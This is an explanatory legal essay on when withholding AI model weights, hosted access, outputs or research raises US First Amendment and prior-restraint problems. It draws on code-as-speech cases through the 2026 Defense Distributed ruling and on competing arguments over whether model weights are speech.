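# When does withholding AI model capabilities raise free expression and prior restraint problems?

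## What is being withheld, by whom, and what is a prior restraint?

AI companies withhold some of what they build from the public, and governments sometimes tell them to withhold more. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders or permission requirements that stop speech before it happens. Whether withholding a model can be a prior restraint depends on what is withheld and who decided to withhold it. Most of the disputes have arisen in the United States, so most of the answers come from American law.

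### What there is to withhold

A model begins as source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read. Engineers then run a training program that adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the weights and the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) together as the entire working model. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, and try to remove any safeguards the developer built in. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for anyone to download.

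Most people use hosted access instead. They send a request over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. The user gets only outputs: text, images, program code, or a step, such as a web search, that other software carries out on the model's instruction.

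A developer can quickly shut off hosted access to a model, but nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. A government worried about weights therefore has to act before release to do much good, and courts distrust restraints imposed at that stage.

Developers withhold capabilities in several ways, often at once. A company may keep the weights private and sell hosted access. It may limit access to vetted users, or hold back a finished model for some months while it runs tests. It may also serve everybody but block certain requests, either by training the model to decline them or by filtering them before they reach it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis by two researchers who want government to restrict dangerous models, give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. They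 call this true censorship, and say that blocking instructions for a biological weapon is closer to banning conduct. The contrast is intuitive, but its legal weight is limited because they also accept that the weapon instructions would still be speech.

The last thing that can be withheld is research, meaning the methods and findings that somebody else could use to build a comparable model. Scientists voluntarily withheld research long before AI. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, perhaps starting with Leo Szilard in February 1940, kept papers out of print because they feared a German atomic bomb. One of those papers reported that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made an error when they measured graphite, turned to heavy water, and never obtained enough of it.

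### Who decides

The physicists' silence kept some knowledge from the world for a while, but it raised no constitutional question because no official had ordered it. The table pairs each possible decision-maker with the things they might withhold.

| Who decides | Research | Weights | Hosted access | Particular outputs | State action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature | Statute making certain findings secret | Statute banning release of some models | Statute limiting who may use a model | Statute forbidding certain answers | Yes |
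| An agency | Order classifying a paper | Licence before release | Licence before foreigners may use a model | Safety test that a model fails by giving certain answers | Yes |
| An official who asks informally | Request to hold back a paper | Request to delay a release | Request to cut off some users | Request to block a topic | Depends on the pressure |
| A developer alone | Unpublished method | Private weights | Vetted users only | Blocked requests | No |

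The First Amendment applies only to state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. *Freedom of Speech* (Killion, 2024), an overview for Congress, describes the Free Speech Clause as principally a constraint on government regulation of private speech. Every cell in the top two rows of the table therefore involves state action, and no cell in the bottom row does. An official's informal request may be mere persuasion or may carry a threat, so courts have to look at the particulars. Judges also belong in the table, in a sense, because an injunction is as much an act of government as a statute, and the case that founded modern prior restraint doctrine concerned an injunction.

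A user who finds a model gone usually cannot tell which row applies, and sometimes more than one does. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company responded by cutting off everyone.

### What makes a restraint "prior"

In the autumn of 1927 a Minneapolis paper, the *Saturday Press*, published nine issues claiming that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging and that the police chief took part in the graft. The county attorney, Floyd Olson, was one of the officials it attacked. He sued under a 1925 state law that classed a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred the publishers from producing any such paper, under that name or another. If they disobeyed, they risked a fine of up to $1,000 or a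 year in jail. Truth was a defence only if the publisher also satisfied the judge that he had good motives and justifiable ends.

In the case that followed, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a scheme in which a publisher must satisfy a judge or face suppression is "of the essence of censorship". Officials whom the paper had wronged could still sue or prosecute for libel after publication. Hughes allowed some exceptions, writing that government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime and could act against obscenity and incitement to violence.

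Defending a government ban on releasing a model in effect means arguing that its dangerous capabilities are like the sailing dates of troopships, which the government may stop people from publishing in wartime. The comparison fits awkwardly because a sailing date is a single fact with one obvious military use, while model weights that can help with a weapon also help with ordinary tasks such as homework and tax returns.

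In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the standard definition of prior restraints, a treatise writer's description of them as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications when issued in advance". Injunctions are the classic example. Ferris Alexander had owned more than a dozen shops and theatres dealing in pornography. After a jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene, the trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that closing the whole business restrained everything else it might have sold. The majority disagreed because he could open a new shop the next day with untainted money and without anyone's permission. Justice Kennedy, in dissent, thought it a grave mistake to let government destroy a bookseller's entire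 lawful stock over a past offence.

Under the majority opinion in *Alexander*, a ruinous fine for releasing a dangerous model would not be a prior restraint, even if fear of the fine stopped developers from releasing the next ten models.

It is less clear whether a statute by itself can be a prior restraint, which matters for the top row of the table. *Alexander* mentions only administrative and judicial orders. A definition from another federal case, *United States v. Quattrone*, quoted in a decision on the case-law site Leagle, also covers laws and regulations that suppress speech for its content before anyone utters it. It is sensible to look at how the law works, as Hughes did in *Near*. A statute that makes a publication criminal and lets prosecutors bring charges afterwards resembles ordinary punishment, while one that requires a licence or lets an official obtain an injunction provides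 for restraint before publication. Mark and Scher also distinguish between kinds of prior restraint. They expect courts to treat an order classifying AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, which is nearly always unlawful, and a licensing scheme for weights or hosted access as an "administrative" one, which can survive if the procedure is fair.

### Why courts treat it as worse than punishment

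Part of the reason is historical. Under the English licensing system, which lapsed in 1695, every press needed a licence, and a state or church censor had to approve everything before publication. The struggle for a free press was largely a struggle to publish without needing permission. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* traces the modern "heavy presumption" against the validity of any system of prior restraint to that struggle.

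The rule needs more support than history, and the better argument for it is that a court knows more after publication than before. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* quotes the Supreme Court on the "special vice" of prior restraints, which is that they suppress speech before anyone has adequately determined that the First Amendment leaves it unprotected. A prosecutor who acts after publication can show a jury the actual words and some evidence of their effects, while a censor must rely on a prediction.

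In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a prior restraint that rested on a weak forecast of harm, in an opinion reprinted in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (2014). A Nebraska judge had barred the press from reporting a murder suspect's confessions before trial, to avoid biasing potential jurors. The Court accepted that publicity might harm the defendant. It applied a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, which weighs the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, against the invasion of free speech. It found that the trial judge's prediction of how jurors would react was speculative, and that nobody had established that milder steps, such as moving or postponing the trial, would fail. The crime had also taken place in a community of 850 people, where rumours would spread whatever the newspapers did. The Court did not rule out such orders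 in every case.

Each of those points also applies to a government that wants to stop a release. It must predict what strangers will do with the model, show that nothing short of a ban would work, and explain what the ban would achieve if people can already download a comparable model.

The legal scholar Meyerson reports that many respected commentators see the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment as a "distinction without a difference", partly because so much emphasis on advance restraints seems to excuse punishment afterwards. The criticism has some force, since a developer that faces prison for releasing a model will probably hold it back as surely as one under an injunction. But an injunction like the one in *Near* requires the publisher to satisfy a judge before speaking again, whereas under a criminal statute the burden is on the prosecutor and the public has already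 had the speech.

### Coverage, protection and the levels of scrutiny

The restraints discussed so far were on newspapers and magazines, which are plainly speech. A file of numbers is a harder case. Lawyers ask whether the First Amendment applies to it at all (coverage) and, if so, whether the restriction violates the amendment (protection).

*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) shows that the First Amendment can cover an act without protecting it. In 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft registration certificate on the steps of the South Boston courthouse to persuade others to oppose the Vietnam War. Congress had recently made it a crime to knowingly destroy such a certificate. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that conduct becomes speech whenever someone intends it to express an idea, but it assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the burning, and still upheld the conviction.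 Similarly, a developer who proves that model weights are speech would be entitled to have a court apply a First Amendment test, but could still lose.

The test in *O'Brien* has four parts, and the government must meet all of them:

1. The rule lies within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
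4. The incidental limit on speech is no greater than the interest makes essential.

Congress may raise armies, so the draft-card law easily met the first requirement. For the second, the Court pointed to the card's uses: it proved that its holder had registered, helped him deal with his draft board, and reminded him to report a change of address. The law also applied to a man who burned his card in private, which suggested that it was aimed at the loss of cards rather than at protest.

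The third requirement usually decides whether the *O'Brien* test applies. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court did not apply the test to a Texas ban on flag desecration because the law was related to suppressing expression (Hudson, *United States v. O'Brien*, 2009).

Free speech law as a whole distinguishes content-based rules from content-neutral ones. A content-based rule restricts speech because of its subject or message, and Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) describes such rules as presumptively unconstitutional. They must pass strict scrutiny, which Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* (2009) describes as requiring the government to show a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. A content-neutral rule regulates speech without regard to what it conveys, and faces only intermediate scrutiny. The *O'Brien* test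 is one version of intermediate scrutiny, and another applies to rules on the time, place and manner of speech. Cleveland State University's *First Amendment*, a law school outline, describes that second version as requiring narrow tailoring to a significant interest, with ample other channels left open. The word "essential" in *O'Brien* sounds stricter than intermediate scrutiny has turned out to be, since by 1989 the Court required only that the means not be substantially broader than necessary.

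Mark and Scher use cannabis to illustrate the difference. A state ban on pictures of the plant in public service announcements is content-based, while a state ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. Rules for AI will often be harder to classify. A requirement that a model never explain how to make a pathogen looks content-based, because it singles out a subject. A rule that delays every model above a certain size looks neutral, though a challenger would surely argue that size matters only because of what large models can tell people. Mark and Scher expect any government approval scheme to contain both kinds of rules, and advise legislators to plan for the stricter test.

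### The questions every case must answer

Any dispute over a withheld model has to get through three questions.

- **Is there state action?** If the developer acted alone, the First Amendment claim ends here, whatever one thinks of the decision.
- **Is the thing restricted covered?** The answer may differ for a research paper, a file of weights, hosted access and a single output, even when all of them come from the same model.
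- **Does the restriction act in advance?** If it does, the government starts under the heavy presumption against prior restraints. If it only punishes afterwards, the challenger can still argue that the rule fails strict or intermediate scrutiny.

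## Is computer code speech?

The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment covers every computer program, which is what programmers have usually meant by the slogan "code is speech" since the 1990s. The federal appeals courts disagree with one another on the question. In the leading cases since 1996, only one court struck down a rule restricting code, and it later withdrew its opinion.

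Whether computer code is speech depends largely on the form it takes. A computer cannot use source code until another program has translated it into object code, which people mostly don't read. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a dispute over files for printing guns, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed how earlier courts had treated the two forms before deciding the case. She found less support for the slogan "code is speech" than people who use it suppose.

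### A book and a disk

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, whether he could send Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* abroad. The book included the printed source code of several ciphers at the back. Officials replied that the book was outside their jurisdiction. When Karn asked about a disk holding the same source code, they classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export it.

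Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal trial judge in Washington assumed that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk and applied the *O'Brien* test. The judge accepted that officials wanted to keep working encryption from foreign intelligence targets, not to suppress Karn's ideas about it.

Anybody abroad could buy the book and type in the code, but typing takes time and introduces errors, so a government concerned with how easily people can use the code may reasonably treat the disk as worse than the book. This argument weakens as scanning improves. No higher court ruled on the distinction, because the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question.

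### Two professors and their encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption algorithm he had devised, but export rules required him to get a licence first. He challenged the licensing rule on its face, meaning as it applied to everybody. Courts allow such a challenge to a licensing rule only if the rule is closely enough connected with expression to create a risk of censorship. So the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, first had to decide whether encryption source code was expression.

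In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges decided that source code was speech. As Krause recounts, they reasoned that people write source code for other people to understand, and they relied on evidence that cryptographers used it to state hypotheses precisely, test them and let colleagues check their work. The majority offered no view on object code because the court had no evidence of its expressive uses. They held that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint on source code, largely because it gave officials too much freedom to refuse licenses.

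Judge Bright joined the majority but wrote separately that encryption source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. Judge Nelson dissented, calling the code a building tool. Nelson thought an academic might share code to show colleagues the machine he had built, but that the machine's ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but never did because the dispute had become moot.

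Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same regulations because he wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

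Krause points out that the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth. The Ninth Circuit had looked at how cryptographers actually used code, while the Sixth was satisfied that programmers *could* use source code to communicate. The Sixth Circuit may not have needed to go so far, since Junger had written his program to teach.

The word "protects" in *Junger* is also misleading. The court decided that the First Amendment covers code, which left open whether the government could still regulate it. It thought courts should consider code's functional side when they weigh the government's reasons, and it chose intermediate scrutiny as the test. Junger might well have lost under that test, but the court returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules, which the government had meanwhile amended, were constitutional.

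### Code written for machines

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures. The court held that the First Amendment did not cover the software as the defendants sold it, because they meant customers to follow the signals mechanically, without using their own judgment.

A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program online, in both source and object code, that removed the encryption from film companies' DVDs. The companies sued under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids trafficking in such tools, and Corley argued that the First Amendment protected his posting.

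The court sorted the ways a programmer might communicate through code by who, or what, receives the message:

- **A computer.** The First Amendment never covers this, because commands that trigger semiconductors are not speech in the constitutional sense, even if one calls them communication.
- **An ordinary user of the program.** The First Amendment may cover this, depending on whether the program conveys something that engages the user's mind. A click to start the program does not count for much.
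- **Another programmer.** The First Amendment covers this, and it covers object code as well as source code, since a skilled person can learn something from either.

The First Amendment covered Corley's posting because it reached other programmers, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that Congress had targeted only the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc. The injunction barring him from posting the program stayed in place.

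A computer can run code posted on a web page, a customer can use it, and a programmer can study it. Taking the code down to stop computers from running it also stops programmers from reading it, so a ban aimed only at what the code does suppresses the text too. *Corley* supports the proposition that code is speech, but the Second Circuit accepted this suppression as incidental, and the case ended with a court order forbidding a man to publish code.

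### New Jersey and the printable gun

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer, including files for the Liberator, an untraceable single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company had already fought the federal government over the same files under the arms-export rules. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened in a letter to sue the company unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for New Jersey residents by 1 August. The company took the files down and for some months sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards.

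That November the New Jersey legislature made it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun, and for anyone to distribute certain files to a person in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The distribution ban covers "digital instructions" that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a firearm or component, in the form of design files or other code that can be displayed as a digital model. The company went back online in 2020, but now screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey.

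Defense Distributed sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. After a long fight over whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case, a New Jersey federal judge dismissed it in 2023. The judge concluded that some code is purely functional and that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to show whether theirs was. He told them what to add and allowed them to amend their complaint, but they appealed instead.

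The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. The plaintiffs, relying on the cases from 1999 to 2001, had asked it to rule that the First Amendment covers all code. Judge Krause, writing for the three-judge panel, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that a court may not presume that it does, because code by its nature carries out functions as well as conveying information.

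### Kerr's critique of protecting all code

Krause drew on an argument that the law professor Orin Kerr made in *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000). Kerr observed that the best way to teach someone how to rob a bank is to rob one in front of them, and that a kick in the shins conveys the concept of a kick in the shins extremely well. The First Amendment protects neither act. An act's capacity to communicate therefore isn't enough to bring it within the amendment, and Kerr saw no reason to treat code more generously.

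Krause gave the same answer to the comparison between code and a musical score. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She noted that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate free speech, and that a manufacturer whose product runs on faulty code cannot always escape liability by calling the code expression.

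Kerr's examples defeat the claim that a capacity to communicate is enough to make something speech, but they apply less well to publishing code. A kick hurts somebody directly, while a program on a website does nothing until somebody runs it, and the person who posted it may never do so. Posting the Liberator files looks more like publishing a manual on bank robbery than like robbing a bank, and a manual is speech, even if the government can sometimes punish its author. The best reply on Kerr's side is that a manual is useful only to a reader who understands it, whereas a person can run a program without understanding any of its code. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. People who use gun files, for example, still have to choose materials, settings and additional software before they can print anything.

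The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court treats information as speech. They cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Court struck down a law that kept pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers, and said that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause read the remark as an aside. The Court had assumed that the data were a mere commodity, and had objected to the state's effort to silence marketing it disliked. The plaintiffs also cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which concerned a recording of a telephone call between union leaders. There the Court compared delivering the recording to delivering a pamphlet, because the purpose was to give the recipient the words.

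Krause thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart. Courts have said that the First Amendment does not cover such charts, although they are full of information, because pilots rely on them much as they rely on a compass. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the chart cases arose when people sought compensation for crashes they blamed on errors in a chart. New Jersey objected to the Liberator files because they worked, so its case is more like a law that forbids anyone to publish an accurate chart, which would raise a different question.

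### The five considerations

In place of a general rule, Krause told courts to examine the facts of each case. Five considerations shape the inquiry:

1. **Technical nature.** Is it source code, object code or something else?
2. **Use in context.** How exactly do the writer and the user interact with it?
3. **Who communicates with whom.** Does a programmer address a person through the code, or does a person address a machine?
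4. **Purpose.** Does the code operate to perform a function, to express an idea, or to do some of both?
5. **What it communicates**, if it communicates anything.

The court drew most of this from the earlier cases. Its attention to actual use resembles *Bernstein*, and the question of who addresses whom comes almost directly from *Corley*. The important change is that a person who wants the First Amendment to apply must now supply facts to show that it does, whereas under *Junger* it was enough to say that something was source code.

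How much a challenger must show is hard to tell, since Krause neither ranked the considerations nor said how many would suffice. In one passage she wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Most published programs would pass that test. In another she required proof that the particular use burdened by the law involves expressing ideas. Suppose a cryptographer shares a program with colleagues for criticism and also sells it to companies that never look at the code. The program passes the first test because it has an expressive use, but it may fail the second if the law restricts only the sales. Later courts will have to choose between the tests, and their choice will matter for model weights, which nobody writes or reads the way programmers write and read source code.

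The plaintiffs gave the court very little to apply any of this to. Their complaint had two defects:

- They had not said which of their files the New Jersey law restricted. Some plainly fell outside it, such as plain-text notes about federal gun statutes. They listed half a dozen technical formats without explaining which were design files, which were ready for a printer, or what a "file concerning" the Liberator contained. It might have been a history of the pistol, for all the judges could tell.
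- On expressiveness, they had alleged that every file was an important expression of "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", and that it had these values in the abstract. Krause treated that as a bare conclusion, which a court must disregard.

She conceded that design files may not fit the division between source and object code, and left that problem for a case with better facts.

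The appeals court did not decide whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint, whether it was content-based, or whether it would survive any level of scrutiny. The trial judge had declined to reach those questions because of gaps in the complaint, and the appeals court did not need to reach them. The decision therefore does not establish that a state may ban gun files, or even that gun files are not speech. It ended the case for these two plaintiffs, who cannot refile, but another publisher can still bring a more carefully pleaded challenge.

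Observers disagreed about who had gained from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that it had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code, provided judges find the code expressive enough. That is right for the Third Circuit, which had not addressed the question before, but the decision is less protective of code than *Junger*.

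### The petition to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs' lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), make the second comparison in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their 10 August request that the Supreme Court take the case (now No. 26-184). They raise two questions, and only one concerns speech. The other is whether New Jersey's federal court could keep a lawsuit after the federal appeals court for Texas had ruled its transfer unlawful and had a Texas judge ask for it back. If the justices took up only the transfer question, they might not address code.

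Blackman and Flores allege that the appeals courts are split over the order of the analysis. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and a court considers the code's function afterwards, when it weighs the government's reasons. The Third Circuit considers function first and may never get to the government's reasons. Blackman and Flores point out that the Supreme Court follows the *Junger* order for threats and incitement, treating the words as speech and then asking when government may punish them. They also complain that a publisher must now write something like an expert's report on its own technology before a court will ask the state to justify itself.

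The conflict with *Junger* is real, since Krause explicitly rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. The broader consensus that Blackman and Flores describe has weaker support. They cite *Corley*, but the Second Circuit said in that case that some communication through code is never speech. They also cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that every other appeals court to consider the matter agreed that code is speech. As they acknowledge, the government had conceded in *Green* that the First Amendment covered the code, so the court did not have to resolve that question.

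They describe the files throughout as "communicative computer code", but the Third Circuit said it could not tell whether the files communicate anything. *Junger* concerned source code that a law professor had written for people to read. A three-dimensional model of a gun part isn't obviously the same kind of thing, so the plaintiffs might struggle in Ohio too. The plaintiffs also turned down an invitation to add the missing facts, which might make the justices prefer to wait for a fuller record. Blackman and Flores answer that more technical detail would not resolve the disagreement between the courts, and that the complaint did explain that the files cannot run by themselves and need human judgment before they produce anything.

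The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition on 18 September. Six days later the Court asked for a response, which usually means that at least one justice wanted a closer look. The state filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case, which requires the votes of four of the nine justices.

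### A Florida publisher tries again

The Third Circuit's approach reached Florida within about two weeks. On 6 February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued the Gatalog Foundation and a Florida company called CTRLPew over websites offering gun files. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over 'Ghost Gun' Blueprints* (2026) reported that state prosecutors built a working Glock-style handgun from code on Gatalog's site. Five days after California sued, CTRLPew filed its own suit in federal court, arguing that California was unlawfully chilling its speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

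In *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, a federal trial court in Florida refused on 27 February to give the company temporary relief on its First Amendment claim. Blackman and Flores, who cite the order as evidence that the New Jersey ruling is spreading, report that the court found the Third Circuit's framing persuasive and adopted its five considerations. The court then found too few facts in the company's pleadings to apply them. It denied relief because the company had not yet shown enough, and did not hold that gun files fall outside the First Amendment.

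CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the company filed on 1 May with a designer named Alexander Holladay and others, responds in places to the five considerations. On technical nature, the plaintiffs allege that their model files contain no instructions for any machine, and that a user needs separate software to generate them. On use, they say that most people open the models on a screen, rotate them, look for hidden jokes and discuss them. They compare the files to photographs and call them digital sculptures.

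Their main example is a pistol frame called the "Joshie Woshie 9". Holladay decorated it with hearts, the words "Cereal Number 1", and a cartoon portrait of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro in the style of the Japanese artist Osamu Tezuka. The words are a joke about Shapiro's position on serial numbers for guns. It is hard to deny that the frame communicates something.

The files in the case probably do not all resemble the political cartoon. One of the CTRLPEW plaintiffs, Jonathan Adams, owns a home-made gun whose grip has broken three times. He wants to print a stronger grip that Holladay has designed, but Holladay says he has withheld the file for fear of California's penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a court considers the particular use that the law burdens, it may treat the cartoon and the grip differently, even though the same designer made both in the same format. These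 are one side's allegations, and California will presumably emphasize the handgun that its prosecutors built.

### Where each ruling binds

A federal appeals court's decision binds federal trial courts only in its own region, and a trial court's decision binds only the parties. The legal force of the slogan "code is speech" therefore varies from state to state.

| Ruling | What happened to the restriction | Where the ruling binds |
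|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Trial judge upheld it | Nowhere |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Court struck it down as a prior restraint | Nowhere, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger* (2000) | Court sent it back for intermediate scrutiny | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee |
| *Vartuli* (2000) and *Corley* (2001) | Court held the trading software outside the First Amendment and upheld the ban on decryption tools | Connecticut, New York, Vermont |
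| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Still in force, with no ruling on whether it is constitutional | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, US Virgin Islands |
| *CTRLPew* (2026) | Trial court refused temporary relief against it | Nowhere beyond the parties |

A programmer in Ohio who posts source code can count on First Amendment coverage. One in New York can count on it if the audience is other programmers, and one in New Jersey must give the court evidence of how people use the code. In most other states, a judge may adopt whichever approach seems best, as the Florida court did.

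Treating code as speech has so far given publishers only modest protection. The two appeals courts whose rulings that code is covered still stand both chose intermediate scrutiny, and Corley, the only publisher whose case went through the full test, lost. No ruling that is still binding held that a restriction on code was a prior restraint. A publisher making that argument has to rely on the reasoning in *Bernstein*, which a judge may find persuasive but is free to ignore.

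## Are model weights speech?

No American court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called the question unclear on 28 October. Court cases about computer code give only partial guidance, because they all involved files that people wrote or designed, while nobody chooses the individual numbers in a model's weights.

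A court may soon have to decide whether model weights are speech. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, the policy writer Dean Ball asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as urging lawyers to move beyond "code is speech" and asking who outside the AI companies could sue. A month later, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reported moves to ban the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. A ban on models that people can download would lead fairly directly to a lawsuit about weights.

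The gun-file case now before the Supreme Court might help a publisher of model weights, but probably not much. Even if the justices agreed with Defense Distributed (2026) that the First Amendment covers all communicative code, the publisher would still have to show that weights are communicative, and perhaps that they are code.

### The case against coverage

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the fullest argument against coverage in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He prints the source code of a toy model next to a sample of weights. Anyone with a rudimentary knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't find a meaning in the weights, and a real model has billions of them. He argues that people write source code partly for each other, while weights serve mainly to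 make a computer carry out inference, the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer. He accepts that there is no clear line between speech and non-speech, but puts weights comfortably on the non-speech side.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover the algorithms for training and running a model, but not the weights. They reason that engineers write algorithms in readable languages, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses, while nobody discusses weights number by number. They also think a company's algorithms might get less protection than a professor's.

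One analogy compares a model to a skyscraper, whose architectural plans express something while its structural plans, with the lift shafts and fire exits, only make the building work. This conflates a building with its drawings. Building codes control what a firm may build, but an architect can presumably still publish a drawing of a tower with no fire exits. Weights are hard to classify because the file is both the drawing and the building, so anyone who receives it has the working model.

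Mark and Scher also liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*, but the judges left that question open. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) presents the analysis as a starting point, and this part of it needs correcting.

In *Securing the Weights*, a conference presentation, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same result by calling weights "predominantly functional". They argue that distributing weights is conduct because people do not use them as a medium of communication. They add that security researchers regard weights as valuable assets that could be stolen. That is true, but it doesn't support their conclusion, because unpublished novels can also be valuable assets at risk of theft, and they are speech.

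Rozenshtein uses a standard similar to "predominantly", under which code is speech only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one. Neither *Junger* nor *Corley* decided coverage by weighing the two roles that way. In the New Jersey gun-file case, Krause excluded *purely* functional code from coverage in one passage, but a file with a single real expressive use is not purely functional, even if nearly everybody who downloads it only runs the model. Rozenshtein, Trevino and Nikolich therefore need a court to go further than that passage.

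The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't by itself settle whether publishing them is speech. A museum that publishes photographs of tablets in an undeciphered script is surely engaged in speech, though nobody can read the tablets. Unlike weights, however, the tablets were originally meant for a reader.

### The case for coverage

In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models. The civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a joint letter in which campaign groups and academics warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Two days later CDT filed a longer comment of its own.

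In that comment, CDT (2024) concedes that weights are "not code" and that people cannot comprehend them directly. This may matter because the earlier courts relied on the fact that some people could read source code. CDT argues that weights are still more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human language or imagery, and because anyone who "reads" them with inference software gets text or pictures that may help with art, study or research.

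This argument depends on the outputs. Running a model is not much like reading its weights, and a person with hosted access gets similar outputs without having the file. If outputs are what count, users have the better claim. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a claim. He says the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's object code is not speech. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data, but he too is defending outputs.

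The claim about scientific dialogue is stronger, and the best evidence for it comes from interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their answers. A researcher runs chosen sentences through a model, records the numbers it computes, and looks for a pattern that corresponds to, say, a fact or a rule of grammar. The researcher may then alter some weights and see whether the answers change as predicted. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that only people within the company examine the inner workings of a closed model. So scientists often can't let others check a claim about the inside of a model without sharing the weights. Sharing them for this purpose resembles the peer review that impressed the majority in *Bernstein*.

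Rozenshtein, drawing on Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, argues that weights are not speech merely because people can learn about a model by studying it. The best way to explain a new kind of padlock is to let someone take one apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. This reasoning is less convincing against a researcher who sends weights as evidence for a broader claim, such as how language models in general store facts.

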